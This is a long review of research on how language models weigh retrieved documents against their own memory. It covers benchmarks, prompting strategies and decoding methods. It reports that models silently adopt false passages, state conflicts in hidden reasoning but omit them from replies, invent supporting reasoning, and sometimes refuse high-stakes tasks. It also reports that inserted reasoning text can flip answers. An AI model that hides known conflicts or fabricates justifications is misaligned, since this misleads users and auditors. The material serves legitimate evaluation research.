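The models nearly always gave up their answers when every passage contradicted them. They kept their answers far more often when one passage agreed, which Xie and colleagues call a strong confirmation bias. The figures only partly support this. An unbiased model would keep its answer half the time when one passage supported it and one contradicted it. ChatGPT did so slightly less often, while GPT-4 did so 65.4% of the time, which is better evidence of a bias. For Llama-2-7B, the order of the passages mattered much more. It kept its answer 33.3% of the time when the supporting passage came first and 82.8% when it came last.

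The models also tended to give the answer that most of the passages supported. *Investigating Context Faithfulness in Large Language Models* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found that paraphrases of a claim influence models more than exact repetition or added detail does. A model may therefore be more likely to follow an error that several websites have each put in their own words than one they have all copied.

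These passages contradict the answer the model gives from memory, which is not always correct. One model answered that Martin Ransohoff produced the film *The Cardinal*, while the contradicting passage correctly named Otto Preminger. Without documents, GPT-4 got 48.7% of the original questions about people, places and works wrong, so a low figure in the table is not necessarily a fault.

### The size of the error and the model's confidence

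Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, separated these cases by checking both the model's closed-book answer and the document's answer against the truth. They wrote more than 1,200 questions about drug doses, news, sports records, years, names and places, each paired with a document containing the answer. They then altered the answers in the documents by different amounts, multiplying most numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10 and moving years by up to a century. They changed names slightly, heavily or comically, so Bob Green might become Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface.

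When the model's own answer was right and the document's was wrong, GPT-4o adopted the document's answer 60.8% of the time and Claude 3 Opus 31.3%. When the document was right and the model's own answer was wrong, both models adopted the document's answer about 90% of the time. The paper's summary table gives GPT-4o a "context bias" of 30.4%, exactly half of 60.8%, apparently because the denominator includes both kinds of case. Anyone quoting the result should check which of the two figures they are using.

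Models adopted large errors from documents less often than small ones. GPT-4o was asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, which the reference source gives as 30 mg. Without a document, it answered 20 mg. It kept that answer when the document gave 3, 12 or 300 mg, but it adopted 45 mg as readily as the correct 30 mg. Readers are also less likely to notice a smaller error like 45 mg.

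The model was less likely to adopt the document's answer when it was more confident in its closed-book answer, measured as the average probability it assigned to that answer's tokens. For each rise of 10 percentage points in confidence, the model became 1 to 4.5 points less likely to adopt the document's answer, depending on the type of question. At that rate, even a rise from no confidence to complete confidence would lower that likelihood by only 10 to 45 points.

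Most of these errors are artificial, but real web pages also mislead models. On the yes-or-no health questions in Zhang and colleagues' *HealthContradict*, GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy fell from 80.2% without a document to 42.3% when given a page supporting the wrong answer. GPT-4o's fell from 77.5% to 64.5%.

Adding more documents had mixed effects. When Wu and colleagues put four similar documents beside the altered one, GPT-4o adopted the false answer 38.3% of the time, down from 58.2%. But when the document was correct instead of altered, adding the four others cut Claude 3 Opus's accuracy from 93.9% to 84.3%.

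### Missing, conflicting and false evidence

A search can fail without returning anything false. Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2025), in *FaithEval*, tested 18 models from 2024 or earlier on about 4,900 questions in three parts:

- *Unanswerable* (2,400 questions). The researchers had a model remove the answer from a passage and leave the rest nearly intact. One passage gives the shares of Dallas commuters who car-pooled and used public transport in 2015, but the question asks about 2009. The correct reply is "unknown".
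- *Inconsistent* (1,500 questions). Two documents support different answers. In one pair, the tiger in *Life of Pi* is called Richard Parker in one document and William Shakespeare in the other. The correct reply is "conflict".
- *Counterfactual* (1,000 questions). A passage supports a wrong answer to a school science question, for example that a branch floats because wood is magnetic. The correct reply is the passage's answer.

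The prompts told the models to use only the context, and in the unanswerable and inconsistent parts they also specified which word to answer with. The last two columns of the table rank the 18 models on the science questions. The first column ranks them by how often they answered correctly without a passage, and the second by how often they agreed with the false passage.

| Model | Replied "unknown" | Replied "conflict" | Rank, no passage | Rank, false passage |
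|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.0% | 94.4% | 3 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 59.9% | 93.2% | 1 | 17 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 48.6% | 85.5% | 2 | 18 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 49.1% | 56.3% | 4 | 15 |
| Command R | 40.9% | 44.3% | 13 | 5 |
| Phi-3-mini | 13.4% | 2.6% | 8 | 1 |

The best model failed to reply "unknown" to 37% of the unanswerable questions, despite an instruction in the prompt to do so. The true failure rate may be higher, because the table's lenient marking counts any reply containing the word "not" as correct. Requiring the exact word "unknown" hardly changes the strongest models' scores, but it cuts Phi-3-mini's score from 13.4% to 6.3%.

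GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the science questions correctly without a passage. When given a false passage, it gave that passage's answer 47.5% of the time. The second figure measures agreement with the false passage instead of correctness, so a model that resisted every false passage would score zero. Ming and colleagues therefore compare two different measures when they present the difference as a sharp decline.

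Phi-3-mini ranked first at following false passages but last at detecting that an answer was missing or that documents disagreed, probably because it repeats whatever looks like an answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked near the top on all three tasks, so a model can follow a document closely and still detect when the document doesn't settle the question.

### Judging whether the context is sufficient

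*FaithEval* creates its unanswerable questions by deleting evidence, but in a working system someone has to judge whether the documents a search returned are enough. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a study from Google and two universities, defines a context as sufficient if it contains enough information to construct a plausible answer to the question, even a false one. If the question is when the Battle of White Mountain took place, a passage that wrongly dates it to 1626 is sufficient, while one that mentions only the executions of 1621 is not. The definition deliberately doesn't require the answer to be true, because a running system has no answer key to compare with.

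The definition of sufficient context allows a reader to combine facts but not to invent a link between them. "Ali lives in Paris" is not enough to tell which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, the context becomes sufficient. Contradictory documents are insufficient unless something in them shows which answer the question calls for.

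The researchers labelled 115 pairs of questions and contexts by hand and compared several automatic judges with those labels. Gemini 1.5 Pro, with one worked example in its prompt, matched 93% of the labels, although with so few pairs the true rate could be from about 88% to 98%. Checking whether the correct answer appears in the text matched 81%, but a tester must already know the answer to use this method.

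They then applied the Gemini judge to three established question sets. In Musique, which requires the model to combine facts from several passages, the judge classified the context as insufficient for 55.4% of the questions, even though the researchers had used the questions meant to be answerable. Some errors on such tests may therefore come from the documents rather than the model.

Models abstained less often when they were given documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%, and GPT-4o's only from 34.4% to 31.2%. Some of this drop is desirable, because the documents answer many of the questions. But when the documents were insufficient, models tended to give wrong answers more often than they abstained, especially when the question required several facts.

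The models also gave correct answers to 35% to 62% of the questions with insufficient context. Sometimes the model already knew the answer. Sometimes the documents supplied part of it and the model added the rest, as when a context named the actresses in a film but not the television role the question asked about. A model can also guess correctly on a yes-or-no question, and some of the judge's labels were wrong.

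Refusing every question with insufficient context would also discard these correct answers. Suppose a model faces 100 such questions, answers 40 correctly and 40 wrongly, and declines 20. Refusing all 100 would prevent 40 errors but lose 40 correct answers. Joren and colleagues therefore combined a label from a smaller sufficiency judge with the model's own estimate of the probability that its answer is right. They fitted a logistic regression to predict wrong answers from these two signals, and the system declined when the resulting score fell below a threshold. Raising the threshold makes the system answer fewer questions but get a larger share of those right.

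At many settings, adding the sufficiency label raised the share of correct answers among those given by 2 to 10% compared with using the model's estimate alone. It brought no improvement for the Gemma model on Musique. Models trained on examples with the answer "I don't know" still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained.

All of these models date from 2024, so the study is more useful for showing how to test abstention than for predicting how a current model will score. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) proposes a stricter test that gives the model each question twice, once with sufficient context and once with the key information missing. To pass, the model has to answer the first version and decline the second. A model that always answers or always declines fails, even though it would get full marks on half of the test.

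Researchers also disagree about how to score correct answers that the documents don't support. If a model answers "1620" when given the passage without a date, Joren and colleagues count this as a success, because they want the model to answer correctly using both the context and its memory. *FaithEval* counts the same answer as a failure. The stricter rule probably suits a system for lawyers, because nobody can check an unsupported answer against the file.

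### Convincing errors and newer models

Most documents that mislead people are more believable than the false statements in *FaithEval*, which contradict school science. In *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested five recent models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-27B) on errors that an informed reader might miss.

The researchers began with 150 difficult exam questions in health, psychology and economics. For each one, a language model picked the wrong option that people would most easily mistake for the truth, rejecting eight questions that had no suitable option. The researchers then kept the 86 questions that every tested model answered correctly at least 80% of the time without a document. If a model followed a false document on one of these, it gave a wrong answer to a question it usually got right on its own.

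Another model wrote a passage supporting the wrong option, without being told whether the option was right. The passage was then rewritten as a casual three-sentence social-media post, an encyclopaedia-style article with citations, and a formal research paper. In one case, a young man has a stab wound and needs fluid drained from around his heart, but the documents recommend draining the space around his lungs.

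In a multiple-choice test, the models read the encyclopaedia-style article, wrote a short justification and chose an answer. For comparison, the researchers added questions from *FaithEval*'s counterfactual part and from Xie and colleagues' set. The models mostly adopted the document's answer on every set except *FaithEval*. They did so most often in psychology, where they also pointed out the conflict least often. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept their own answers more often than the other three. The *FaithEval* sample had at most 25 questions, so the exact adoption rate is uncertain, but the low rate fits the earlier finding that models resist extreme errors.

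Only about a third of the justifications mentioned any conflict. When a model did mention one, it was much more likely to keep its own answer. Luo and colleagues distinguish two ways of going wrong:

- In *silent adoption*, which was the more common, the model gives the document's answer and shows no sign of having noticed a conflict.
- In *flagged adoption*, the model points out the conflict and gives the document's answer anyway. Gemini and Qwen did this most.

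Flagged adoption is less harmful because the reader has a reason to check. But a model may mention a conflict in its reasoning and leave it out of its reply. Chat products often hide the reasoning, so to most users this looks the same as silent adoption. Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen mentioned the conflict substantially more often in their reasoning than in their replies, while Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned it more often in its reply. A tester who reads only the reasoning could therefore overestimate how often the first three models tell users about a conflict and underestimate how often Claude does.

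### Correcting the document or refusing the task

People more often ask a model to do something with a document than to choose between options, so the researchers placed each document in a request with either low or high stakes. For the stab wound, the low-stakes request was to expand someone's personal study notes, and the high-stakes request was to update an emergency department's protocol. A judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, recorded whether each reply completed the task, pointed out the conflict and corrected the false claim.

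GPT-5.4 usually did the task and had the highest rate of corrections when it did. Claude Sonnet 5 refused more often, particularly when the stakes were high, but was less likely to point out the conflict when it went ahead. A developer who chose Sonnet 5 for its caution would still need to check the documents it writes.

The two strategies overlap. The researchers read 74 refusals and found only nine that offered nothing. In about 60% of the refusals, the model objected to the document's clinical accuracy. In some of the others they describe, the model made the key correction and supplied a revised draft, which is close to what GPT-5.4 did when the judge recorded the task as completed.

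Luo and colleagues expected a careful model to comply less and point out conflicts more often as the stakes rose and as the document looked more authoritative. No model did this consistently. Only GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 completed fewer tasks when the stakes were high, and the models pointed out conflicts about as often regardless of the stakes. Sonnet 5 also complied less as the documents became more formal, while the others hardly changed. It is debatable whether a formal style should make a model more suspicious, because a mistake in an official-looking paper can do more harm, but a real research paper deserves more trust than a social-media post.

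Plausibility had a clearer effect. Each false article's plausibility score was the average of the five models' ratings, from 0 (impossible) to 3 (already true). The models flagged nearly all the articles at the bottom of the scale but only about 25% of those at the top. This result is partly circular, because the same models rated the articles and were tested on them, and a model that doesn't detect an error has no conflict to report. Even so, all five had reliably answered correctly without a document, so being able to give the right answer did not ensure that a model would flag an article that contradicted it.

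The models had no instructions on how to treat doubtful documents, so a builder might get better results by adding such instructions. The models could also all answer correctly without the documents. On less familiar subjects, they would have had less basis for rejecting a document.

### What the model should do

These tests disagree about what counts as a good reply to a false document. Like *FaithEval*, *HalluLens* (2025), a collection of tests for invented content, holds that an answer should match the context even if the context is wrong. A document may differ from the model's memory because it is newer or private, or because the user is asking about an imagined case. *ClashEval* has good evidence for relying on newer documents. GPT-4o answered 8.8% of its news questions correctly from memory and 97.1% with the right article.

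However, *FaithEval*'s false passages don't illustrate these reasons well. What makes branches float is neither recent nor private information, and the question isn't presented as hypothetical. The only reason to answer that wood is magnetic is the instruction to use only the context.

Wu and colleagues think a model should give the true answer, whichever source it comes from. They cite the Google search summaries of 2024 that recommended eating rocks and putting glue on pizza, presumably because the system had found satirical or mistaken pages. *To Trust or Not to Trust?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) develops this view into a rule called situated faithfulness, under which a model should adjust its trust in a document according to its confidence in its own knowledge and in the document.

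A model can be confident and out of date. For example, a tariff that changed last month may contradict a figure that appeared thousands of times in the model's training data. Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch For LLMs?* that methods for making models more factual can also make them overconfident and less faithful to the context. A developer who improves either factuality or faithfulness therefore has to test the other again.

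Luo and colleagues think the model should tell the user about the conflict as well as choose the right source. This is the safest policy when nobody can tell in advance whether the document or the memory is wrong, because the user may know that the document is a new price list or a draft with errors. But when Ming and colleagues told models to report conflicts and then gave them ordinary, consistent documents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 90% to 85% and GPT-4o's from 85% to 83%. The policy also doesn't work when the model fails to detect the conflict, or when the system has nowhere to put a warning, such as software that copies a date from each contract into a spreadsheet.

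A tester can avoid part of the dispute by choosing what to measure. *Thomson* (2026), a report on a model tested partly for legal work, uses *FaithEval*'s unanswerable and inconsistent questions but leaves out the counterfactual ones. It links the unanswerable questions to declining when case materials are incomplete, and the inconsistent ones to spotting contradictions between retrieved documents. A lawyer would want a model to do both, whether or not they think it should follow a document that contradicts known facts.

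### How the scoring rule changes the ranking

Changing the rule can reverse a comparison between models even when their replies stay the same. The table uses the *ClashEval* cases where the model's memory was right and the document was wrong.

| Model | Gave the true answer | Gave the document's answer | Gave neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 58.5% | 31.3% | 10.2% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 43.6% | 40.1% | 16.3% |
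| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.8% | 49.0% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 60.8% | 6.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7% | 62.6% | 13.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 20.8% | 52.9% | 26.3% |

Wu and colleagues' *ClashEval* scores models on whether their answers are true, which puts Claude 3 Opus first and GPT-3.5 fifth. Scoring them on whether they follow the document would put GPT-3.5 first and Opus last. GPT-4o loses points on *ClashEval* for accepting false documents and on *FaithEval* for rejecting them. *FaithEval*'s falsehoods contradict common knowledge, while many of *ClashEval*'s are small changes to obscure figures, so a model that resists obvious errors and accepts subtle ones would do badly on both tests.

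Neither score rewards a reply for disclosing a conflict between the document and the usual answer. The reply "The passage says 1626, but the usual date is 1620" contains both dates, so a program that only looks for the expected one would pass it under either rule. A program that requires a single date would have to reject the reply or pick one of the two. The comparison between GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 has a similar problem. Refusing to write a hospital protocol keeps a false claim out of it as well as correcting the claim does, but GPT-5.4's corrections are more useful if the user also needs a finished protocol.

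A builder should therefore define a good reply before comparing models, and may need a different definition for each kind of document. For a contract, the system should report what the text contains, even if the terms are unusual, but repeating a false dose from a page on the open web is a failure. If the builder records separately which answer the model gave, whether it mentioned the conflict and whether it completed the task, they can apply another scoring rule later without rerunning the models.

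## Getting the model to weigh documents against its memory

The easiest way to influence which source a model follows is to name that source in the prompt. Many prompts for document systems also tell the model to check that the passages are reliable before answering, but Lai and Huang found that this combination can make a model more likely to repeat a false passage.

### Instructions to check the passage

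For *FutureBench*, their set of 3,629 questions with true, false and insufficient passages, Gemini 3 Flash wrote all the passages in the same news style and at similar lengths. The researchers tested six models closed-book, then kept the passages the same and changed the instructions:

- The *baseline* prompt tells the model to use both the passage and its own knowledge, and to give the answer it believes if they conflict.
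- The *checking* prompt tells it to check that the passage is relevant, sufficient and consistent, then to answer mainly from the passage or abstain.
- The *warning* prompt tells it that the passage may be deliberately misleading and that its own knowledge takes precedence.

The table covers 1,827 questions about events from January 2020 to April 2024, before the training cutoffs of the five models tested. The figures for the warning prompt are calculated from the published rates for two groups of questions, those each model could answer from memory and those it couldn't.

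| Model | Adopted false answer: baseline | Checking | Warning | Correct with true passage: baseline | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% | 74.8% | 22% | 92.3% | 62.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 87.0% | 25% | 85.8% | 64.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82.1% | 91.6% | 66% | 84.2% | 65.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 86.8% | 64% | 82.9% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9% | 86.8% | 53% | 77.4% | 55.9% |

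One question asks whom Joe Biden nominated as health secretary in December 2020, and the false passage names Julian Castro. With the baseline prompt, o4-mini correctly answered Xavier Becerra, but with the checking prompt it answered Castro.

The check probably failed because it mostly tested whether the passage was relevant, sufficient and consistent rather than whether it was true. A well-written false passage passes, and the model then follows the instruction to answer mainly from it. The prompt did allow the model to use its own knowledge to spot obvious contradictions, but a plausible wrong name isn't an obvious contradiction.

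The instruction often led o4-mini to replace correct answers with false ones. Its adoption of false answers rose by 60.4 percentage points on questions it had answered correctly without a passage, and by 41.1 points on the others.

When the passages were true, the same prompt made models too cautious. GPT-5.1 no longer answered 550 questions correctly, abstaining on 536 of them. On 186 questions, it repeated the false passage but declined to answer from the true one.

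### Separating the check from the priority

The checking prompt changes two things at once, because it adds a check and also gives the passage priority. To separate them, Lai and Huang wrote a further prompt that tells the model to prefer the passage in a conflict but doesn't ask for a check. They compared the three on false passages about 902 events from December 2025 to April 2026, after the models' training cutoffs. These are the shares of false answers adopted:

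| Model | Baseline | Passage priority, no check | Passage priority with check |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95.1% | 97.0% | 92.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.7% | 96.7% | 79.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 95.1% | 97.5% | 95.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 93.6% | 97.0% | 92.8% |
| o4-mini | 82.3% | 97.3% | 95.6% |

Giving the passage priority raised adoption in every model, and adding the check lowered it. For Llama, the check lowered adoption by more than the priority rule had raised it, while for o4-mini it removed less than 2 of the 15 points the rule had added. The difference between the last two columns doesn't isolate the effect of the check, because the prompts also differ in other ways. For example, the prompt without a check lets the model answer from memory when the passage is insufficient, while the checking prompt tells it to abstain.

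The results differ for events after the models' cutoffs because the models have little memory of them to displace. Without a passage, the six models correctly answered only 1.3% to 10.0% of all 1,802 questions about these events. With the baseline prompt, they already adopted 71.6% to 94.1% of the false answers. Checking lowered this rate in three models, made no significant difference in two and raised it in o4-mini.

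Where the rate fell, the models mostly abstained rather than answering correctly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped adopting the false answer on 247 questions, but it answered only four of them correctly and abstained on the rest. Its accuracy with true passages fell from 71.6% to 56.0%. A model that has no memory of an event can reject a false passage about it only by rejecting passages more often in general, including true ones.

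### What the warning restores

On the older events, the checking prompt led models to adopt the false answer to some questions they had got right with the baseline prompt. The warning prompt restored the correct answer to between 82.5% and 98.9% of those questions, and accuracy with true passages stayed within a percentage point of the baseline.

The recovery figure sounds better than the overall result because it covers only questions the model had already answered correctly despite the false passage. Across all the older questions, the models still adopted 22% to 66% of the false answers. Only o4-mini was tested with the warning on the 902 newest events. It adopted 75.2% of the false answers, compared with 82.3% at baseline, and its accuracy with true passages fell by 2.5 points.

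*FutureBench* gives no separate result for passages that correctly update what a model remembers. The warning could do harm with such passages, so a builder should test it on them before using it.

Gemini wrote the passages and marked the replies, and no person checked the marks. GPT-5.1 agreed with Gemini's marks on 92.0% of a balanced sample of 200 replies and 99.4% of a larger set of 6,314. Most of the differences between prompts are far too large to come from marking errors.

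### Having the model state both answers

Lai and Huang also tried telling o4-mini to settle on its own answer before comparing it with the passage. It adopted slightly more false answers than at baseline, 84.1% against 82.3%. That prompt asked for the final answer only. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, had the model write the comparison out. For a passage that dates the Battle of White Mountain to 1626, the steps would be:

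1. Give the answer that the passage supports (1626).
2. Give the answer from memory (1620).
3. Decide whether the two agree.
4. If they don't, find the statement that causes the conflict and judge whether it contradicts established facts.
5. Resolve the conflict and answer.

The researchers took 2,250 questions from three established sets and had Gemini 2.5 Flash alter the supporting passages in four ways. The same model then answered the questions under three conditions: a standard prompt, an instruction to override the context when it conflicts with established facts, and the five steps.

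| Change to the passage | Standard prompt | Conflict instruction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped name | 58.4% | 79.3% | 88.0% |
| Logical contradiction | 56.0% | 75.4% | 83.2% |
| Shifted date | 68.8% | 70.0% | 71.3% |
| Added distractors | 68.8% | 69.2% | 69.9% |
| Average | 63.0% | 73.5% | 78.1% |

One extra instruction produced about two-thirds of the improvement. The five steps improved on it only for swapped names and contradictions, where a single statement causes the conflict. Removing step 4 cut the average to 65.1%, and removing step 3 cut it to 66.0%, so stating two answers achieves little on its own.

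The altered passages often still contained useful evidence. The model scored 44.7% without any passage and 63.0% with altered passages and the standard prompt. Some of the gain may therefore come from reading the rest of the passage more carefully rather than from weighing it against memory.

The method also lowered accuracy on the original, accurate passages, from 84.9% with the standard prompt to 67.2% with the five steps. If a share f of the passages is wrong, the method gains 15.1f points on those and loses 17.7(1 − f) on the rest, so it improves overall accuracy only when f is above 54%. A search system that returned wrong passages that often would need fixing first.

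The full five-step procedure takes roughly three times as much computation as a standard answer. Using it only where a conflict seems likely should reduce this. Chen and colleagues had Gemini rate each case for contradiction, then used the full procedure on the 30% with the highest ratings. This scored 68.5% on the altered passages, while choosing 30% at random would have scored about 67.5%, so the selection hardly helped.

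Gains on newer models were smaller. Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 scored between 76.0% and 79.4% on the altered passages with the standard prompt, and the five steps added 2.2 to 4.6 points.

### What the written reasoning reveals

Chen and colleagues tested whether the written reasoning that seems to explain a model's choice between sources actually controls its answer. They inserted into the reasoning the false statement that no conflict existed and the model would trust the context completely. Gemini's accuracy fell from 78.1% to 28.0%. The five steps had also improved the three Claude models' answers, but the insertion hardly changed their accuracy. The inserted text also worked as an instruction to trust the passage, so even Gemini's drop may be partly due to following that instruction.

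*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) compared the reasoning that models wrote when different instructions led them to opposite answers. It tested eight model configurations on 200 questions, each paired with a false document. In one condition, the model saw the document after giving its own answer. In another, the model was told to rely on its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors.

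The same model gave opposite answers to the same question in 71 cases. Jeripity Venkata removed phrases such as "the document says" and measured how similar the two pieces of reasoning were in meaning. Similarity averaged 0.784, compared with 0.817 when the model gave the same answer both times and 0.140 for unrelated questions. When asked about Tsutomu Seki, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recalled in both replies that he was an astronomer, had discovered a famous comet and taught the guitar. It accepted the document's claim that he was a politician in one reply and rejected it in the other.

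A reader therefore can't learn much about a model's choice from the facts it recites. But the similarity score mainly reflects subject matter, so two texts about the same astronomer would score highly even if one sentence reversed the argument. Each model contributed only 3 to 13 pairs. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning changed reliably with its answer.

As in Jeripity Venkata's earlier experiment, the instruction predicted behaviour much better than the models' confidence ratings did. On obscure subjects, a model was more likely to follow the document when it reported lower confidence. However, confidence explained only about 2% of the variation in whether the model had known the fact, and for Claude the link between confidence and choice reversed from one instruction to another.

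A model can invent reasoning to support a document. When a false document placed The Hague in Douglas County, Llama 4 Maverick wrote that it had found a village of that name in Nebraska, but there is no such village. Auditors should therefore check the answer against the sources instead of relying on the model's explanation.

### Changing the scores behind each word

Anyone who runs an open model can also change how it picks words. Before choosing a token, a model gives every candidate a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. *Context-aware decoding*, which Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced, calculates the scores twice, with and without the documents, and combines them:

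adjusted score = (1 + a) × score with context − a × score without context

The number a sets the strength of the adjustment, and zero gives ordinary decoding. Suppose a is 0.5 and there are two candidate answers:

| Candidate | Score with context | Score without context | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document's answer | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 × 2.0 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.75 |
| Memory's answer | 2.2 | 3.0 | 1.5 × 2.2 − 0.5 × 3.0 = 1.80 |

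With ordinary decoding, the answer from memory scores slightly higher than the document's answer, 2.2 to 2.0. If these were the only candidates, the answer from memory would have a probability of 55%. The document had raised the score of its own answer by 1.5 and lowered the other by 0.8. The method adds half of each change again (a = 0.5), which gives the document's answer a probability of 72%. In this example, any a above about 0.09 is enough to put the document's answer ahead.

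A passage that leaves the scores unchanged has no effect, whatever the value of a. But the formula doesn't depend on whether the document is right, so it would favour 1626 or 1620, whichever the document gave.

The method can also promote a very unlikely word. Suppose a third candidate scores −4 with the context and −12 without it, and a is 1. Its adjusted score is 4, higher than the 3.5 for the document's answer, even though the candidate is about 400 times less likely than that answer when the model has the context. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that such methods therefore need a rule limiting the choice to plausible words.

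In the original tests, Shi and colleagues used a = 0.5 for summaries and a = 1 for knowledge conflicts. On questions whose passages contained a swapped answer, LLaMA-30B gave the passage's answer 9.6% of the time with ordinary decoding and 37.7% with the adjustment. On a set of news articles, the adjustment raised the score for how well the model's summaries agreed with the source from 76.8 to 87.8.

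FLAN-T5 11B, which had further training to follow instructions, had less to gain because it already followed 73.0% of the altered passages. It improved only to 77.1%, and its accuracy on the unaltered passages fell from 85.5% to 82.5%.

The second set of scores roughly doubles the computation, as *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) notes. The method also needs access to the model's probabilities, so it doesn't work with a commercial service that returns only text.

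### Adjusting the strength word by word

A fixed strength works poorly when some passages conflict with the model's memory and others agree with it. *AdaCAD* (2024) reports that context-aware decoding cut performance by about 24% when the two agreed. AdaCAD therefore recalculates the strength, a, for every token. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's probabilities with and without the passage, which is zero when they match and grows as they differ. The highest value of a in an answer averaged 0.45 for conflicting passages and 0.28 for passages that agreed.

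*CoCoA* (2025) also uses the model's confidence with and without the context. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) adds a switch that reverts to the model's scores without the context when the passage seems to contribute nothing, so that tiny differences can't change the answer.

Detecting a conflict between a document and the model's memory doesn't show which is right. In *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) sorted questions by whether each model knew the answer, then paired them with true or false passages. The table shows exact-match accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B. The first three columns cover 400 questions each, and the last covers an established set of ordinary questions with gold documents.

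| Method | Passage right, memory wrong | Passage wrong, memory right | Both right | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 89.5% | 1.0% | 86.0% | 60.4% |
| Context-aware decoding | 25.8% | 0.3% | 36.3% | 21.9% |
| AdaCAD | 81.3% | 0.8% | 82.3% | 57.2% |
| CoCoA | 26.5% | 0.3% | 30.8% | 33.7% |
| Adaptive Regime Routing | 85.8% | 15.8% | 88.3% | 48.4% |

With ordinary decoding, the models already followed the passage almost every time, so pushing them further towards it could correct few errors, and it damaged the wording of their answers. Qwen stopped too early, shortening "Greenland shark" to "Greenland", while Llama-3-8B copied out whole sentences after giving the right answer. Exact-match scoring marks both as wrong, so part of the drop in score comes from format. The original tests used older models that often ignored their passages, which probably explains much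 of the difference in results.

Adaptive Regime Routing, the researchers' own method, compares the model's highest probability with and without the context at each token. If the model is more confident with the context, the method strengthens the context's influence. Otherwise it shifts back towards the model's memory. It was the only method that resisted a useful share of false passages, with 15.8% to 33.3% of answers correct across four models. However, Qwen's score on the ordinary questions in the last column fell by 12 points, and the method relies on confidence, which doesn't guarantee accuracy.

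No fixed mixture of memory and context solves the problem either. When Jiang and colleagues moved Llama-3-8B from memory alone to a mixture weighted three-quarters towards the context, its accuracy rose from 2% to 71% with correct passages but fell from 92% to 18% with false ones.

### Changing the model's parts or its training

Another approach acts inside the network. Attention heads are the units that carry out attention in each layer. Some seem to pass on information from the context, while others bring up remembered facts. PH3, one of the methods Hagström and colleagues tested in *CUB*, finds these heads and switches some of them off. Switching off memory heads should make the model follow the context more, and switching off context heads should make it rely more on memory. Finding the heads takes a lot of work, but answering then takes no more computation than usual.

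The heads' roles may not be stable. Fouilhé and colleagues cite earlier work in which context heads and memory heads swapped roles after a slight change in the degree of conflict, so suppressing a single head may not work reliably. *SPARK* (2026) learns how much the feed-forward layers should contribute for each input, which avoids a fixed choice of parts. It adjusts these layers because they are thought to hold much of the model's factual knowledge.

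Fine-tuning changes the model's weights instead. The version in *CUB* trains a model on relevant, irrelevant, conflicting and empty contexts, so that it learns when to use the text and when to ignore it. The training examples therefore need to vary in content, rather than in order as they would if the aim were to make the model read every position equally well.

### Seven methods on the same questions

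Researchers usually test each method on the problem it was designed to solve. *CUB* (Hagström et al., revised 2026) compares seven methods on 11 models and three datasets. CounterFact consists of short synthetic statements, Natural Questions pairs real questions with Wikipedia passages, and DRUID pairs real claims with evidence from the web. Some methods need access to the model's internals, so they could not be used with every model.

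The main score depends on the type of context:

- With a *gold* context, the model scores 1 if it gives the answer that the context supports.
- With a *conflicting* context, it also scores 1 for following the context, even if the context is false.
- With an *irrelevant* context, it scores 1 if it gives the same answer as it did with no context, whether or not that answer was right.

The last rule measures stability, so a model can lose a point by replacing a wrong guess with an honest abstention. These are the average scores, as percentages, for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

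| Method | CounterFact, conflicting | CounterFact, irrelevant | Natural Questions, gold | Natural Questions, conflicting | Natural Questions, irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.9 | 84.5 | 76.2 | 65.0 | 31.0 |
| Selected prompt | 98.6 | 35.3 | 75.8 | 66.7 | 29.1 |
| Separate checks | 11.6 | 100.0 | 66.1 | 52.2 | 73.3 |
| Fine-tuning | 62.3 | 81.0 | 59.6 | 52.7 | 48.1 |
| PH3, memory suppressed | 84.0 | 54.1 | 75.3 | 64.4 | 26.9 |
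| PH3, context suppressed | 27.6 | 82.8 | 76.4 | 66.1 | 30.9 |
| COIECD | 9.1 | 90.6 | 76.2 | 60.1 | 40.8 |
| ACD | 11.5 | 96.9 | 76.3 | 62.1 | 44.6 |

COIECD and ACD are variants of the decoding method. COIECD identifies tokens where the sources conflict, and ACD reduces the influence of context that leaves the model uncertain. In the "separate checks" method, the model evaluates the passage's relevance and its own answer's faithfulness separately, then corrects itself.

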